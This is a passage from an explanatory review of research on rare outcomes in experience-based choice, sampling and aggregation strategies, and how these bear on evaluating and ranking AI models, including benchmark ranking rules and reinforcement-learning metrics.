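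Small samples explain only part of the gap. Some experimenters required participants to make 100 draws, and others gave readers the frequencies that another participant had actually seen. Across such experiments, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with individual results from 3.5 to 26.1. These experiments mostly offer one safe option, so their average should be compared with a gap of about 20 points. A large part of the gap therefore remains, though some of these methods distort the result. For instance, if a participant never saw the 32, the matching description becomes a choice between 0 for certain and 3 for certain, and everyone makes the same choice.

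Wulff and colleagues therefore examined 3,681 choices in which the observed frequencies happened to lie within a tenth of the true probabilities. The gap persisted across these choices and in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately.

Reliance on recent draws may explain part of the remainder. Participants showed it only when they decided for themselves when to stop, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop just after a result that decides their choice, which would make their last draws agree with it. Another possible cause is that people give rare outcomes the wrong weight in memory or judgement, even after seeing them at the right rate. The evidence on this is split, with 12 of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed pointing to underweighting in choices from experience and 14 to overweighting.

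### When the rare outcome is also extreme

Other experiments suggest that people give extreme outcomes too much weight. When a gamble's two results are equally likely, people choose as if the best and worst results in the whole experiment were more common than they are. They take more risks with high-value options than with low-value ones. The usual explanation is that extreme results are easier to remember. A serious AI failure is both rare and extreme, so the tendency to underweight rare outcomes would work against the tendency to overweight extreme ones.

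Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, combined rarity and extremity in one experiment with 250 students. The students chose repeatedly between pictures of doors, and after each choice they saw what both doors had paid. Every choice counted towards their earnings. The safe and risky doors in a pair had the same mean payoff. The rare result was the largest gain or loss in the experiment for one group, and 0, in the middle of the range, for the other.

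| Usual result (90%) | Rare result (10%) | Safe door | Share of risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | 0 | +36 | 91% |
| −40 | 0 | −36 | 7% |
| 0 | +40 | +4 | 24% |
| 0 | −40 | −4 | 79% |

Rarity had by far the larger effect. Participants took the risky door in about 85% of choices when the rare result was the bad one and in about 16% when it was the good one, a difference of about 70 points. Extremity reduced the neglect of rare results by 12 points for bad results and 18 for good ones, but people still risked the rare loss of 40 in 79% of choices. They almost certainly saw this loss, since each participant made 288 choices, about half of them between the two loss doors, and would have seen it about 14 times.

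A simple model reproduces most of this pattern. It assumes that people recall three past results per door at random and pick the door with the better average. A result that occurs 10% of the time has only a 27% chance of being among the three, so long experience doesn't help much if people recall so few results. Mason and colleagues matched the behaviour more closely by assuming that people are 5% more likely to recall extreme results.

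The estimate for extremity rests on two comparisons of gains with losses, so a general willingness to take more risks with gains would produce the same numbers. "Extreme" here also means only the largest number on offer. Losing 40 points is much less serious than having a customer database deleted, and the effect of extremity could well be stronger when the loss is serious.

### Language models that choose from experience

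Language models now make such choices too, for example as agents that decide which tool to use. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small commercial models, choose between two options for 100 rounds. After each round, the models received both options' outcomes. In one task, the safe option always gave 0, while the risky one gave 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, a mean of −0.1. The models chose the risky option in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 71% for people.

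The models reached this result differently from people. After a loss of 10, they avoided the risky option for one round and then mostly went back to it. Averaged over four tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched a rule that picks whichever option paid better in the previous round, compared with 67% for people. This rule is win counting with a memory of one round, so if an option wins 90% of rounds, the rule picks it about 90% of the time. Listing the full history in every prompt would have let the models compute the averages, but it only slightly reduced their reliance on the last result.

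*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports different results for newer models. The study presented gambles to 20 models, either with stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a calculator that always picks the higher expected payoff. Their choices changed only modestly when past payoffs replaced stated odds. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 correlated below 0.5 with the calculator, and their choices changed much more. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference, although smaller open reasoning models still chose very differently between the two formats.

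In a card game with repeated feedback, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models moved to the better decks sooner than people and generally reacted more strongly to losses. So the two small models' neglect of rare losses can't be taken as typical of language models. But neither of the later studies repeated the task with the rare loss of 10, and Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it remains unclear whether current models would neglect that loss. If they did choose as people do, the mechanism could still differ, as *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cautions.

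### People who see an AI system fail

A direct test would have people sample two AI systems, one of which fails rarely but seriously, and then choose between them. A limited search found no such experiment. The closest it found was *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), in which participants watched an AI tool produce diagrams and then bid to use it. The average bid was $0.27 among those who had seen one error, $0.24 among those who had seen three, and $0.21 among those who had seen five. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no clear difference.

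Other research suggests that people overreact to errors. In a loan-decision experiment in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants who had seen the adviser fail strayed one and a half times as far from its recommendations as those who had seen only correct advice. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* reviews evidence that a single visible mistake can sharply reduce trust in an algorithm, even one that outperforms people. One proposed reason is that people expect machines to be flawless. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also reports that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is.

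These findings are compatible with the neglect of rare outcomes. Research on trust mostly concerns people who have already seen an error, whereas many participants in sampling experiments never see the rare outcome. Small samples can also make failures seem either rarer or more common than they are. Suppose a model fails in 1% of trials and many people each try it ten times. About 90% of them see no failure and may think the model is safe. The rest see a failure rate at least ten times the true one and have reason to be alarmed.

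All of this assumes that people notice the failure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only when someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Those errors were constant, and a rare one would presumably be even harder to detect. In the sampling paradigm, a loss of 32 appears on the screen as −32, whereas a response that discloses an address or invents a legal citation may look like good work.

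### From money gambles to AI evaluations

A developer who tries two models in a chat window for an afternoon is in nearly the same position as the students in Haifa. The developer draws a few free samples, decides when to stop, and then makes one choice. The part of the gap that comes from missed outcomes applies fully here, because it depends on probability rather than psychology. It also doesn't depend on the size of the loss. In the earlier example, Model A earns 10 but loses 2,000 in 1% of trials, while Model B earns a steady 8. After seven trials of each, 93% of people would have seen A beat B every time.

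The rest of the gap is harder to apply to decisions about AI models. In the 2004 experiment, the two options' average payoffs never differed by more than 0.2 points, which was worth less than half a cent, and in the doors experiment they were equal. People who chose the option that usually did better therefore lost almost nothing on average, so their choices don't show that they would ignore a large loss they had seen. Higher stakes change behaviour somewhat. In one experiment covered by Wulff and colleagues, participants drew 33 times instead of 11 when the payments were ten times higher, but a gap of 13 percentage points remained.

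The students also played their chosen option only once per problem. For a single play, it is reasonable enough to prefer a 90% chance of losing nothing to a certain small loss. A company that releases a model repeats the gamble with every user, so the mean outcome matters much more. People seem to adjust somewhat for repeated play, since participants with long-run goals drew 34 samples, compared with 23 for those with short-run goals.

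Professional evaluators usually have a written score table, so their comparisons don't depend on memory or the order of trials. Fixing the number of trials in advance also keeps them from stopping right after a persuasive result. But a table of only four trials can easily miss a rare outcome. If a rare outcome does appear in the table's summary, evaluators may give it too much weight, as people tend to do when they read a description of outcomes.

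Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, argue that experts and laypeople often disagree about a risk because one group has read about it and the other knows it from direct experience. The 2004 paper's example is vaccination: parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure, while few doctors have ever seen one. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who has used a model every day without incident may think it is safe, while a reviewer who reads that it leaks data in one conversation out of 10,000 may want to block it, even though both may have their facts right.

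## Experiments and simulations: piecewise and comprehensive sampling

Someone comparing two chatbots might ask both every question and note which answer was better, or use each chatbot for a week in turn. Psychologists call the first approach piecewise sampling, in which people switch between options after one draw or very few, and the second comprehensive sampling, in which they draw many times from one option before turning to the other. A draw in these experiments corresponds to a trial of a model.

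Later experiments have mostly failed to find the link, suggested by an early study, that piecewise samplers tend to count wins and comprehensive samplers tend to average. Such a link would concern evaluators who alternate between models, because counting wins gives little weight to a rare disaster.

### The proposed link between switching and win counting

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig proposed the link in 2010. Their example is the choice from the 2004 experiment between a 10% chance of 32 (option A) and a certain 3 (option B). Three draws from A give 32, 0 and 0, and three draws from B give 3, 3 and 3. Win counting picks B because it wins two of the three rounds, while averaging picks A because its mean is 10.67 against 3. A is slightly better in the long run, with a true mean of 3.2, but this small sample overstates that mean more than threefold.

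To test the idea, they pooled four published studies that used the sampling paradigm. They kept only decisions in which the participant had seen every outcome of both options at least once, so that missed outcomes could not explain the results. That left 1,223 decisions by 233 people.

They measured switching as the number of switches divided by the maximum possible, which is one less than the number of draws. The rates ranged from 0.02 to 0.95, with one cluster near 0.1 and another near 0.5. The median was 0.16, or about three switches in 20 draws. They called people above the median frequent switchers, although many of them switched on far fewer than all of their draws.

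Hills and Hertwig then worked out which option each rule would have picked from the draws each person had seen. If a round contained several draws from an option, they used the average of those draws. The two rules usually picked the same option, but they disagreed on at least one decision for 59 frequent and 55 infrequent switchers. In those decisions, win counting fitted the frequent switchers better and averaging fitted the infrequent ones better. Frequent switchers also drew fewer samples, but when Hills and Hertwig used both switching and sample size to predict choices, only switching made a difference.

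Frequent switchers chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome in 60% of their choices, compared with the 65% expected if all of them had counted wins. For infrequent switchers, the share was 52%, compared with the 47% expected if all of them had averaged. Among people who read descriptions of the same options, it was 42%.

The difference between 0.60 and 0.52 has not held up. *Switch rates do not influence weighting of rare events* (Soo and Rottman, 2018) reports that Hills and Hertwig published a correction to that analysis in 2017, and that the corrected relationship between switching and underweighting was not significant. The relationship was significant in another analysis in the correction, which included people who had never seen the rare outcome. But a person who has seen only zeros from A and only threes from B has no reason to choose A. Soo and Rottman object, convincingly,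 that it is odd to say such a person underweights the 32.

The link between switching and win counting still held, but it rests on little data. The person had seen every outcome and the two rules disagreed in only 104 of the 1,818 decisions in the pooled studies.

The link is also only a correlation. Alternating between options might lead people to compare them round by round, or people who already intend to count wins might alternate because it makes counting easier. Hills and Hertwig said they couldn't tell which. They speculated that both habits might come from a person's goals, since someone who wants a good result most of the time would care about rounds, and someone who wants the best long-run total would care about averages. Memory is another possible common cause. *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice* (Hof, Zilker and Pachur, 2025) cites one study in which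 people with less working memory drew samples in smaller batches, and another in which people under memory load relied more on simple tallies. If poor memory produces both habits, making people switch less often would not make them compare averages.

### A dispute about memory and switching

The correlation is harder to interpret if people change how often they switch as they learn. A model that Cleotilde Gonzalez and Varun Dutt proposed in 2011 implies that they do. In this model, people store each outcome they experience as a separate memory and recall frequent and recent outcomes more easily. The value of an option is the sum of its remembered outcomes, each weighted by the probability of recalling it. People try both options at first, then choose the one with the higher value more and more often.

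Gonzalez and Dutt meant the model to cover both the sampling paradigm and the repeated-choice paradigm. In repeated choice, every draw counts toward earnings, so people have to balance learning about the options against earning from the better one. The average switching rate fell in both paradigms as the number of draws rose, and Gonzalez and Dutt concluded that the same memory process operated in both.

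Hills and Hertwig replied in *Two Distinct Exploratory Behaviors in Decisions From Experience* (2012) that the decline in switching in the sampling paradigm was an illusion created by averaging over people. Frequent switchers stop sampling early. Suppose ten people switch on half of their draws and stop after eight, while another ten switch on a tenth of theirs and stop after 30. The average switching rate falls from 30% over the first eight draws to 10% afterwards, although each person's rate stays the same.

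To avoid this problem, they divided each person's sequence of draws into ten equal parts, so that both short and long sequences contributed to every part. The average switching rate was then roughly constant. They also compared the first and last quarters of each person's draws. In one set of data, 23 people switched less towards the end and 22 switched more. In another, 18 switched less and 20 switched more. In the repeated-choice experiment, 98 of 100 people switched less.

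Hills and Hertwig argued against the model. If one option gradually gains value in memory, people should return to it more and switch less, but individuals showed no such general trend. The model also draws the number of samples at random from the observed distribution, so it can't explain why frequent switchers stop sooner. Its setting for how often people simply repeat their last choice had to differ widely between the two paradigms, and the direction of the difference varied by data set. The values were 0.22 for sampling and 0.48 for repeated choice in one set, and 0.63 and 0.09 in another. Hills and Hertwig granted that the model predicted final choices at least as well as any rival.

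Gonzalez and Dutt replied that switching still declined when they controlled for the length of the search. They also argued that sampling takes time even when draws are free, and they took the small number of draws as a sign that people look for the better option and stop once they think they have found it. Hills and Hertwig reported a constant switching rate in an experiment by Hau and colleagues, but Gonzalez and Dutt reported a decline in the same data, including at the individual level.

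Gonzalez and Dutt re-examined the question in *Exploration and exploitation during information search and consequential choice* (2016), using 988 searches by 74 people. Between the second and tenth draws, the switching rate fell from 0.40 to 0.23, and the share of draws from the option with the higher expected payoff rose from 0.52 to 0.60. Switching declined among both piecewise and comprehensive samplers. Half of the searches had ended by about the tenth draw, so some of the fall in the overall switching rate could still be due to frequent switchers dropping out. Gonzalez and Dutt later published a *Corrigendum* (2016), which should be checked before reusing the article's figures.

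They predicted that each person would choose the option with the higher average among the draws that person had seen. This prediction was about equally accurate for piecewise and comprehensive samplers. If piecewise samplers had mostly been counting wins, it should have been less accurate for them, at least when win counting and averaging disagreed. But the two rules agree in most decisions, so the comparison could easily miss a modest difference.

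Neither side has settled whether people switch less as free sampling goes on. If they do, a person's switching rate partly reflects the outcomes they happened to see. Someone who draws a 32 early may stay with that option and later choose it, and would then look like an infrequent switcher who averages. Experiments in which the researcher sets the switching rate avoid this problem.

### Experiments that set the order of sampling

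In *Patterns of information search in experience-based choice*, Wegier and Spaniol (2014) had each participant use both sampling methods to draw numbered marbles from two virtual bags. In one task, participants looked for the bag with the larger share of a target number, and in the other, the bag with the higher average number. Piecewise sampling gave more accurate answers in both tasks, although participants drew fewer marbles with it.

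This is evidence that people can switch often and still judge averages well. But the task specified what to look for, whereas people choosing between gambles decide for themselves what counts as better. Soo and Rottman also point out that the marble problems differ considerably from the usual gambles, in which one option has a rare and extreme outcome.

Soo and Rottman first simulated 13 of the usual gambles, with 40 draws each and ten different switching rates, to find out when the two rules disagree. A person who switches only once has a single round, which the option with the higher average wins, so the rules can't disagree. With more switching, the rules disagreed more often in most of the gambles, up to about half of the time. When they disagreed, win counting chose the option a person would choose if they neglected the rare outcome in 97.6% of cases.

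Soo and Rottman describe win counting as a fairly good heuristic for the gambles that produced the most disagreement, because those gambles had nearly equal expected payoffs. That reasoning would not justify counting wins for a model that usually earns 10 but loses 2,000 in 1% of trials.

In the first experiment, 100 people recruited online made 40 draws for each of six gambles, 20 from each option. Half had to switch between options exactly once, and the other half after every draw. The experimenters fixed the outcomes so that everyone saw the rare outcomes at the intended rate. People chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome in 46% of decisions when they switched once and in 51% when they switched after every draw, a difference that chance could easily produce.

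The second experiment let 500 people decide when to switch between the two options, but they had to switch 3, 20 or 37 times. After 40 draws, again, they chose between a 10% chance of 32 and a guaranteed 3. Among those who saw the 32, 57% chose the guaranteed 3 after 3 switches, 52% after 20 and 54% after 37. In the last two experiments, 800 people online and 100 students in a laboratory sampled as they liked.

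The table compares the 2010 data with the three experiments in which the rules could disagree. It gives the share of choices that matched win counting among decisions where the rules disagreed. For the 2010 data and the experiments with free sampling, the shares are Soo and Rottman's estimates for people who never switch and people who always switch.

| Data | Decisions | Least switching | Most switching |
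|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies from 2010 | 104 | 35% | 77% |
| Set number of switches, online | 182 | 57% | 43% |
| Free sampling, online | 258 | 34% | 46% |
| Free sampling, laboratory | 192 | 31% | 38% |

None of the three new experiments found a significant effect of switching, and in the one that set the number of switches, the non-significant effect was in the opposite direction from the 2010 study's. Each experiment had more usable decisions than that study. Participants in the laboratory experiment also made a similar number of draws and switched at a similar rate to those in 2010, so different sampling behaviour is unlikely to explain the different results.

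The experiments are still too small to rule out a link. For win counting, the range of plausible effects that Soo and Rottman calculated for each experiment included a change of more than 20 percentage points between no switching and constant switching. Their evidence against an effect on underweighting is stronger, particularly in the laboratory experiment. A large effect like the one in 2010 seems unlikely, but a small one could exist.

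### Stopping after a rare outcome

In Soo and Rottman's experiments, the last outcome people saw before they stopped did predict their choices. Suppose someone alternates between a certain 3 and a risky option, and sees 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 and then 32. Before the last draw, both averaging and win counting favour the certain 3. The 32 raises the risky option's average to 8, so averaging now favours it, but win counting still favours the certain 3. Someone who stops here has seen the 32 in one of four draws from the risky option, although it occurs in one out of ten.

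People who stopped just after a rare outcome usually chose as if they overweighted it. In the online experiment with free sampling, 20% of them chose the option consistent with neglecting the rare outcome, compared with 44% of those who stopped after a common one. In the laboratory, the shares were 20% and 55%. When the rules disagreed, 79% of online choices made after a rare outcome matched averaging, compared with 55% after a common one. The laboratory figures were similar.

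This too is a correlation, because the participants decided when to stop. Seeing the 32 may have changed their minds, or people who were already hoping for a big win may have stopped when it came. Either way, averaging is easy to mislead when the data end at a striking result. An evaluator who tests a model until it first fails, and then divides one by the number of trials, has the same problem. If p is the true failure rate, the average of these estimates is

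$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

For a model that fails in 1% of trials, this comes to about 4.7%. The last trial would affect win counting less, but only because win counting is insensitive to all rare results, including those that occurred at their true rate. Fixing the number of trials in advance removes the bias without losing the information in rare results.

### A simulation of 24 sampling strategies

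Experiments with people can't easily separate how someone samples from how that person compares the options. Hof and colleagues separated the two by simulating samplers. Each sampler followed a three-part strategy, and any setting of one part could be combined with any setting of the others.

The search rule determines which option the next draw comes from. The sampler picks its first option at random and then, after each draw, switches with a fixed probability. A sampler with a switching probability of 1 alternates on every draw, while one with a probability of 0.1 makes ten draws on average before it switches.

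The comparison rule turns the draws into a running lead, D. One version compares totals:

$$D = \frac{\text{total drawn from A} - \text{total drawn from B}}{100}$$

The other counts wins:

$$D = \text{rounds won by A} - \text{rounds won by B}$$

A round is an unbroken run of draws from the option where the sampler started, followed by an unbroken run from the other option. It ends when the sampler switches back. The option with the higher average in that round wins it, whatever the margin.

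The search stops as soon as either option's lead reaches a threshold, and the sampler chooses that option. The thresholds were 1, 2 and 3, which mean leads of that many rounds for samplers that count wins, and leads of 100, 200 and 300 points for samplers that compare totals.

Hof and colleagues simulated 24 strategies, which combined four switching probabilities, two comparison rules and three thresholds. They ran each strategy 300 times on 60 choice problems, for a total of 432,000 simulated choices. Every problem offered a sure payoff and a risky option with one better and one worse outcome, all between 0 and 200 points. The better outcome was rare in 20 problems, the worse one was rare in another 20, and neither was rare in the rest. The two options' expected payoffs always differed by 6 points, and the risky option had the higher one in half of the problems. Most strategies stopped within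 25 draws, which is close to what people do.

Switching more often made samplers more likely to choose the option with the higher expected payoff if they compared totals, but less likely if they counted wins.

The result for totals arises because a sampler that rarely switches gives its first option a head start. Suppose a sampler starts with an option that always yields 60 points, and has a switching probability of 0.1 and a threshold of 100 points. In 90% of runs, it draws from the same option again, reaches a total of 120 and chooses that option without having tried the other. The choice then depends on where the sampler started, and is right about half of the time. A sampler that alternates between the options draws from each nearly equally often, so the difference between the totals reflects the payoffs.

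Hof and colleagues used totals because a lead in averages settles near the true difference, which may be too small ever to reach the threshold. Unlike running totals, averages account for unequal numbers of draws, and an evaluator who fixes the number of trials has no threshold that one model could reach first. The advantage of switching in this part of the simulation therefore doesn't apply to an evaluator who averages a completed set of trials.

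The result for win counting carries over. When a sampler switches often, its rounds are short and most of them contain no rare outcome. The option that is usually better wins most rounds, so the sampler chooses it even if its expected payoff is lower. Requiring a larger lead helped only partly. Samplers took more draws, so lucky streaks were less likely to decide the choice. But samplers also became less likely to choose the option with the higher observed average, because more samples contained rare outcomes, which barely affected the win count.

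When the bad outcome was rare, frequent switching made the win-counting samplers more willing to take the risky option. People in sampling experiments show the same pattern. When Hof and colleagues fitted the standard probability-weighting equations to the simulated choices, the win-counting samplers appeared to underweight rare outcomes, although their rules don't distort probabilities. The samplers that compared totals and seldom switched appeared to overweight rare outcomes, largely because of the head start. A mixture of strategies might therefore help explain why reviews of human choices find underweighting in some experiments and overweighting in others.

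### How longer rounds change the result

In the earlier example, batches of 100 trials were long enough for the steady Model B to win most rounds against Model A, which loses 2,000 in 1% of trials. For batches of any size n up to about 1,000, B wins with probability

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

Model B's chance of winning a batch is 10% for batches of 10 trials, just over 50% for batches of 69 and 95% for batches of 300. Counting wins over batches of at least 69 trials therefore ranks Model B first, as averaging does.

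The general reason is that the average of a long batch lies close to the true mean. If the trials are independent and the batches are long, the earlier formula for normally distributed rewards applies approximately to batch averages, with an extra factor of √n. The probability that A's batch has the higher average is then about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

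As n grows, this approaches 1 if A's mean is higher and 0 if B's is higher. When all trials form a single round, the two rules are the same.

Some pairs of options need very long rounds before the one with the higher mean wins reliably. A 10% chance of 32 has a mean only 0.2 higher than a certain 3, and its standard deviation is 9.6, so the gamble would need rounds of about 1,000 draws to win 75% of them. Its share of wins also doesn't rise steadily with round length. With ten draws per round, a single 32 gives an average of 3.2, so the gamble wins 65% of rounds. With eleven draws, a single 32 gives an average of only 2.9, so the gamble needs two and wins only 30% of rounds. An evaluator who counts wins over batches should therefore check whether the result holds for other batch sizes.

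Longer batches also leave fewer rounds to compare. A thousand trials in batches of a hundred make only ten rounds, and winning six of them to four is weak evidence that a model is better. If the rewards are meaningful enough to average within a batch, there seems to be little reason not to average all of them.

### A larger set of human choices

Hof and colleagues then looked for the link between switching and win counting in human data. They selected 5,627 decisions by 1,877 people from the sampling experiments that Wulff and colleagues had collected for their review. Each decision was between a certain payoff and a risky one with two possible gains. Comparing totals correctly predicted 72% of the choices, and counting wins predicted 68%. The two rules made opposite predictions in only 1,010 decisions, and win counting was right in about 56% of those.

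Among these 1,010 decisions, people who switched more often were less likely to choose the option that win counting predicts. The 2010 result was the opposite, but it came from about a tenth as many decisions. In the simulation, win counting did best with little switching and comparing totals did best with a lot of it, so Hof and colleagues suggest that people may combine sampling and comparison in ways that help them find the better option. They call the analysis approximate.

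Part of the reversal could come from using totals instead of averages. Suppose someone draws 16 times from the risky option, sees one 32 and fifteen zeros, and then draws five times from an option that always pays 3. The risky option has the higher total, 32 against 15, but the certain one has the higher average, 3 against 2, and wins the only round. If the person chooses the certain option, the choice fits win counting and not totals, although the person may have compared averages. Such cases are most likely among people who seldom switch between options, the group in which Hof and colleagues found the most apparent win counting. They acknowledge that the choice between totals and averages explains some of the difference from 2010, as does the earlier study's smaller dataset.

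The new analysis therefore weakens the evidence for the 2010 link but doesn't establish the opposite one. The relationship changes direction depending on how the comparison rule is defined, and it doesn't appear when experimenters control the switching, so it is a poor basis for predicting how any particular person will combine results.

### Alternating between models without counting wins

The order of the trials and the rule for combining them are separate decisions. With the draws from the 2010 example, an evaluator who alternates between the options might get 0, 3, 0, 3, 32, 3, while one who finishes the risky option before starting the certain one gets 0, 0, 32, 3, 3, 3. The risky option averages 10.67 and the certain option averages 3 in both cases, but the win count changes. Alternating gives three rounds, of which the certain option wins two, whereas testing in blocks gives one round,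 which the risky option wins.

Alternating between models helps because server load, outside software and the habits of human graders can all change during a test. If all of Model A's trials run on Monday and all of Model B's on Friday, any such change looks like a difference between the models. Alternating spreads the change over both. Evaluators can still average the rewards, because alternating doesn't require them to score the trials in pairs.

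Recording too little during the trials limits which aggregation rules the evaluator can use later. If the evaluator records only which of two answers is better, there is no way to recover how much better it was. A slightly clumsier answer and an answer that deleted a customer's records both count as one loss. If the evaluator also records a score for each answer and notes any harm, they can count wins, average the scores or apply another rule to the same trials.

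Reviewers who read transcripts and form an overall impression are more like the people in these experiments. Reading order could still influence them somewhat, since Soo and Rottman's results don't rule out a moderate effect. But asking them to read all of one model's transcripts before the other's would be a weak safeguard against neglecting rare failures. It would be better to have them score each transcript as they read it, and to apply a rule chosen beforehand to the scores.

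## Benchmark data: how much the rule changes the ranking

Once every trial has a score, an evaluator can try another aggregation rule with almost no extra work. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 rules on the same results. These included plain averages, head-to-head win counts, election methods, and statistical models that estimate how hard each question is. Twenty reasoning models, including gpt-oss and Phi-4, attempted 30 problems from each of four mathematics competitions held in 2024 and 2025. Each model tried each problem 80 times, and each trial scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

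### How closely 72 rules agreed

To compare two rankings, Hariri and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Let C be the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. For n models without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers τ by about 0.01. The study used τ-b, a version that adjusts for ties.

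The reference ranking ordered the models by mean accuracy over all 80 trials. The table shows how well the other 71 rules agreed with it. The last column gives the best agreement that any rule reached with only one trial per question.

| Benchmark | Average τ | Lowest τ | Rules with an identical order | Best τ from one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 20 | 0.78 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 19 | 0.80 |
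| HMMT 2025 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 34 | 0.79 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 26 | 0.86 |

With all 80 trials, a typical rule therefore reversed about four to six of the 190 pairs. The lowest agreement, 0.68, means about 30 reversed pairs. It came from versions of minimax, an election method that ranks each candidate only by its worst head-to-head defeat. On HMMT 2025, the lowest agreement came from Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidates with below-average scores. On AIME 2025, agreement was 0.78 for majority judgment, which ranks by median grade.

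Cutting the number of trials changed the ranking more than changing the rule usually did. With one trial per question, even the best rule reversed roughly 13 to 21 pairs, because single-trial scores vary widely. On AIME 2024, for example, Phi-4 averaged 70.5% and Phi-4-plus 75.3%, but Phi-4's score on a single pass through the 30 questions ranged from 56.7% to 80.0%. Both models' single-pass scores had a standard deviation of about five points. If these scores follow a bell curve, one pass each would put Phi-4 first about a quarter of the time.

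On three of the benchmarks, the best rule for a single trial also used one extra answer per question, generated at temperature 0. These extra answers made the ranking more stable. But on HMMT 2025, where the temperature-0 ranking differed most from the ranking under random sampling, they made the rule's ranking slightly less accurate. With all 120 questions pooled, they lowered agreement from 0.87 to 0.79.

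A stable ranking can still differ from the one an evaluator wants. On the pooled questions, a version of Nanson's method came closest to reproducing its own 80-trial ranking from one trial per question, with a τ of 0.89. Its agreement with mean accuracy was only 0.81, lower than that of plain averaging.

### What pass-or-fail scoring explains

Much of the agreement probably follows from arithmetic. In pass-or-fail trials, as explained earlier, one model's win rate against another minus its loss rate equals the difference between their pass rates. Any rule that ranks models by wins minus losses will therefore give the same order as mean accuracy. Rankings that match for this reason are more useful for checking the software than for evaluating the rules.

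Among the rules that gave different orders, the election methods treat each question as a voter that ranks the models, so they mistakenly count tasks instead of trials. Another rule gives extra weight to questions that few models solve.

The choice of models also affects how closely the rules agree. Mean accuracy on HMMT 2025 ranged from 8% to 55%, and almost any sensible rule will rank a model at 55% above one at 8%. Kendall's τ gives such an easy pair the same weight as a close one. Someone choosing between the top two models needs to know whether the rules agree on that pair, which is hard to tell from an average τ of 0.95.

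For 11 of the models, Hariri and colleagues also sorted answers into ordered categories instead of only pass or fail, using signals such as format, length and a verifier's judgement. With one trial per question, eight representative schemes agreed with mean accuracy at 0.82 to 0.86. These categories still grade mathematical answers, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer. If a test gives 0 both to an agent that gives up and to one that deletes a customer's records, all 72 rules receive the same data for the two failures. Agreement among the rules is therefore no evidence that the choice of rule is harmless when failures differ in severity.

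### Graded scores in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced graded, badly skewed scores earlier. On the usual Atari scale, where an average human scores 1, two of the algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues compared scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*. The benchmark has 55 games, so this one game adds more than 0.9 to each algorithm's mean. Playing all the other games at human level would add only slightly more.

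For this reason, many researchers reported the median score across games instead. The median has the opposite weakness, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it. It also takes many runs to estimate, and each run is expensive because it requires training an algorithm from scratch and then testing it. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games and concluded that a reliable median needs about 50 to 100 runs, whereas most papers on that benchmark had used three or five.

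The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, is a compromise between the mean and the median. The evaluator pools the runs from all games, so with ten runs on each of 26 games, it is the average of the middle 130 of 260 scores. One game with exceptionally high scores can't dominate the result, and detecting a given improvement takes fewer runs than with the median.

It works poorly on individual pass-or-fail trials. If the pass rate p lies between 25% and 75%, discarding the two outer quarters leaves an interquartile mean of

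$$\frac{p - 0.25}{0.5}$$

If a model passes more than 75% of its trials, all its failures fall in the discarded quarter and the result is 1, so a model that passes 80% ties with one that passes 99%. An evaluator could avoid this by applying the measure to pass rates per task, but the measure would then discard the tasks on which the model does worst.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggested measures that concentrate on poor results. One is the mean of the worst quarter of runs, a form of conditional value at risk. Another is the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores x fall short of a target, usually 1:

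$$\text{average of } \max(0,\; 1 - x)$$

Scores above the target earn no extra credit, so a triumph in *James Bond* can't make up for failure elsewhere.

The choice of measure can decide which algorithm ranks first. Across the 55 Atari games, Rainbow appears to have a larger share of runs scoring above any threshold below 2, while IQN has a larger share above higher thresholds, so neither dominates the other in the sense defined earlier. The optimality gap favours Rainbow because it depends only on scores below 1, while a measure that emphasises very high scores favours IQN.

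Another comparison reversed when both algorithms were scored by the same rule. CURL's published result was the best of ten evaluations during training, and it looked better than the result for the older algorithm DER. When Agarwal and colleagues also took the best of ten for DER, it scored far above CURL's published result. Taking the maximum is an aggregation rule too, and it inflates scores by selecting lucky results.

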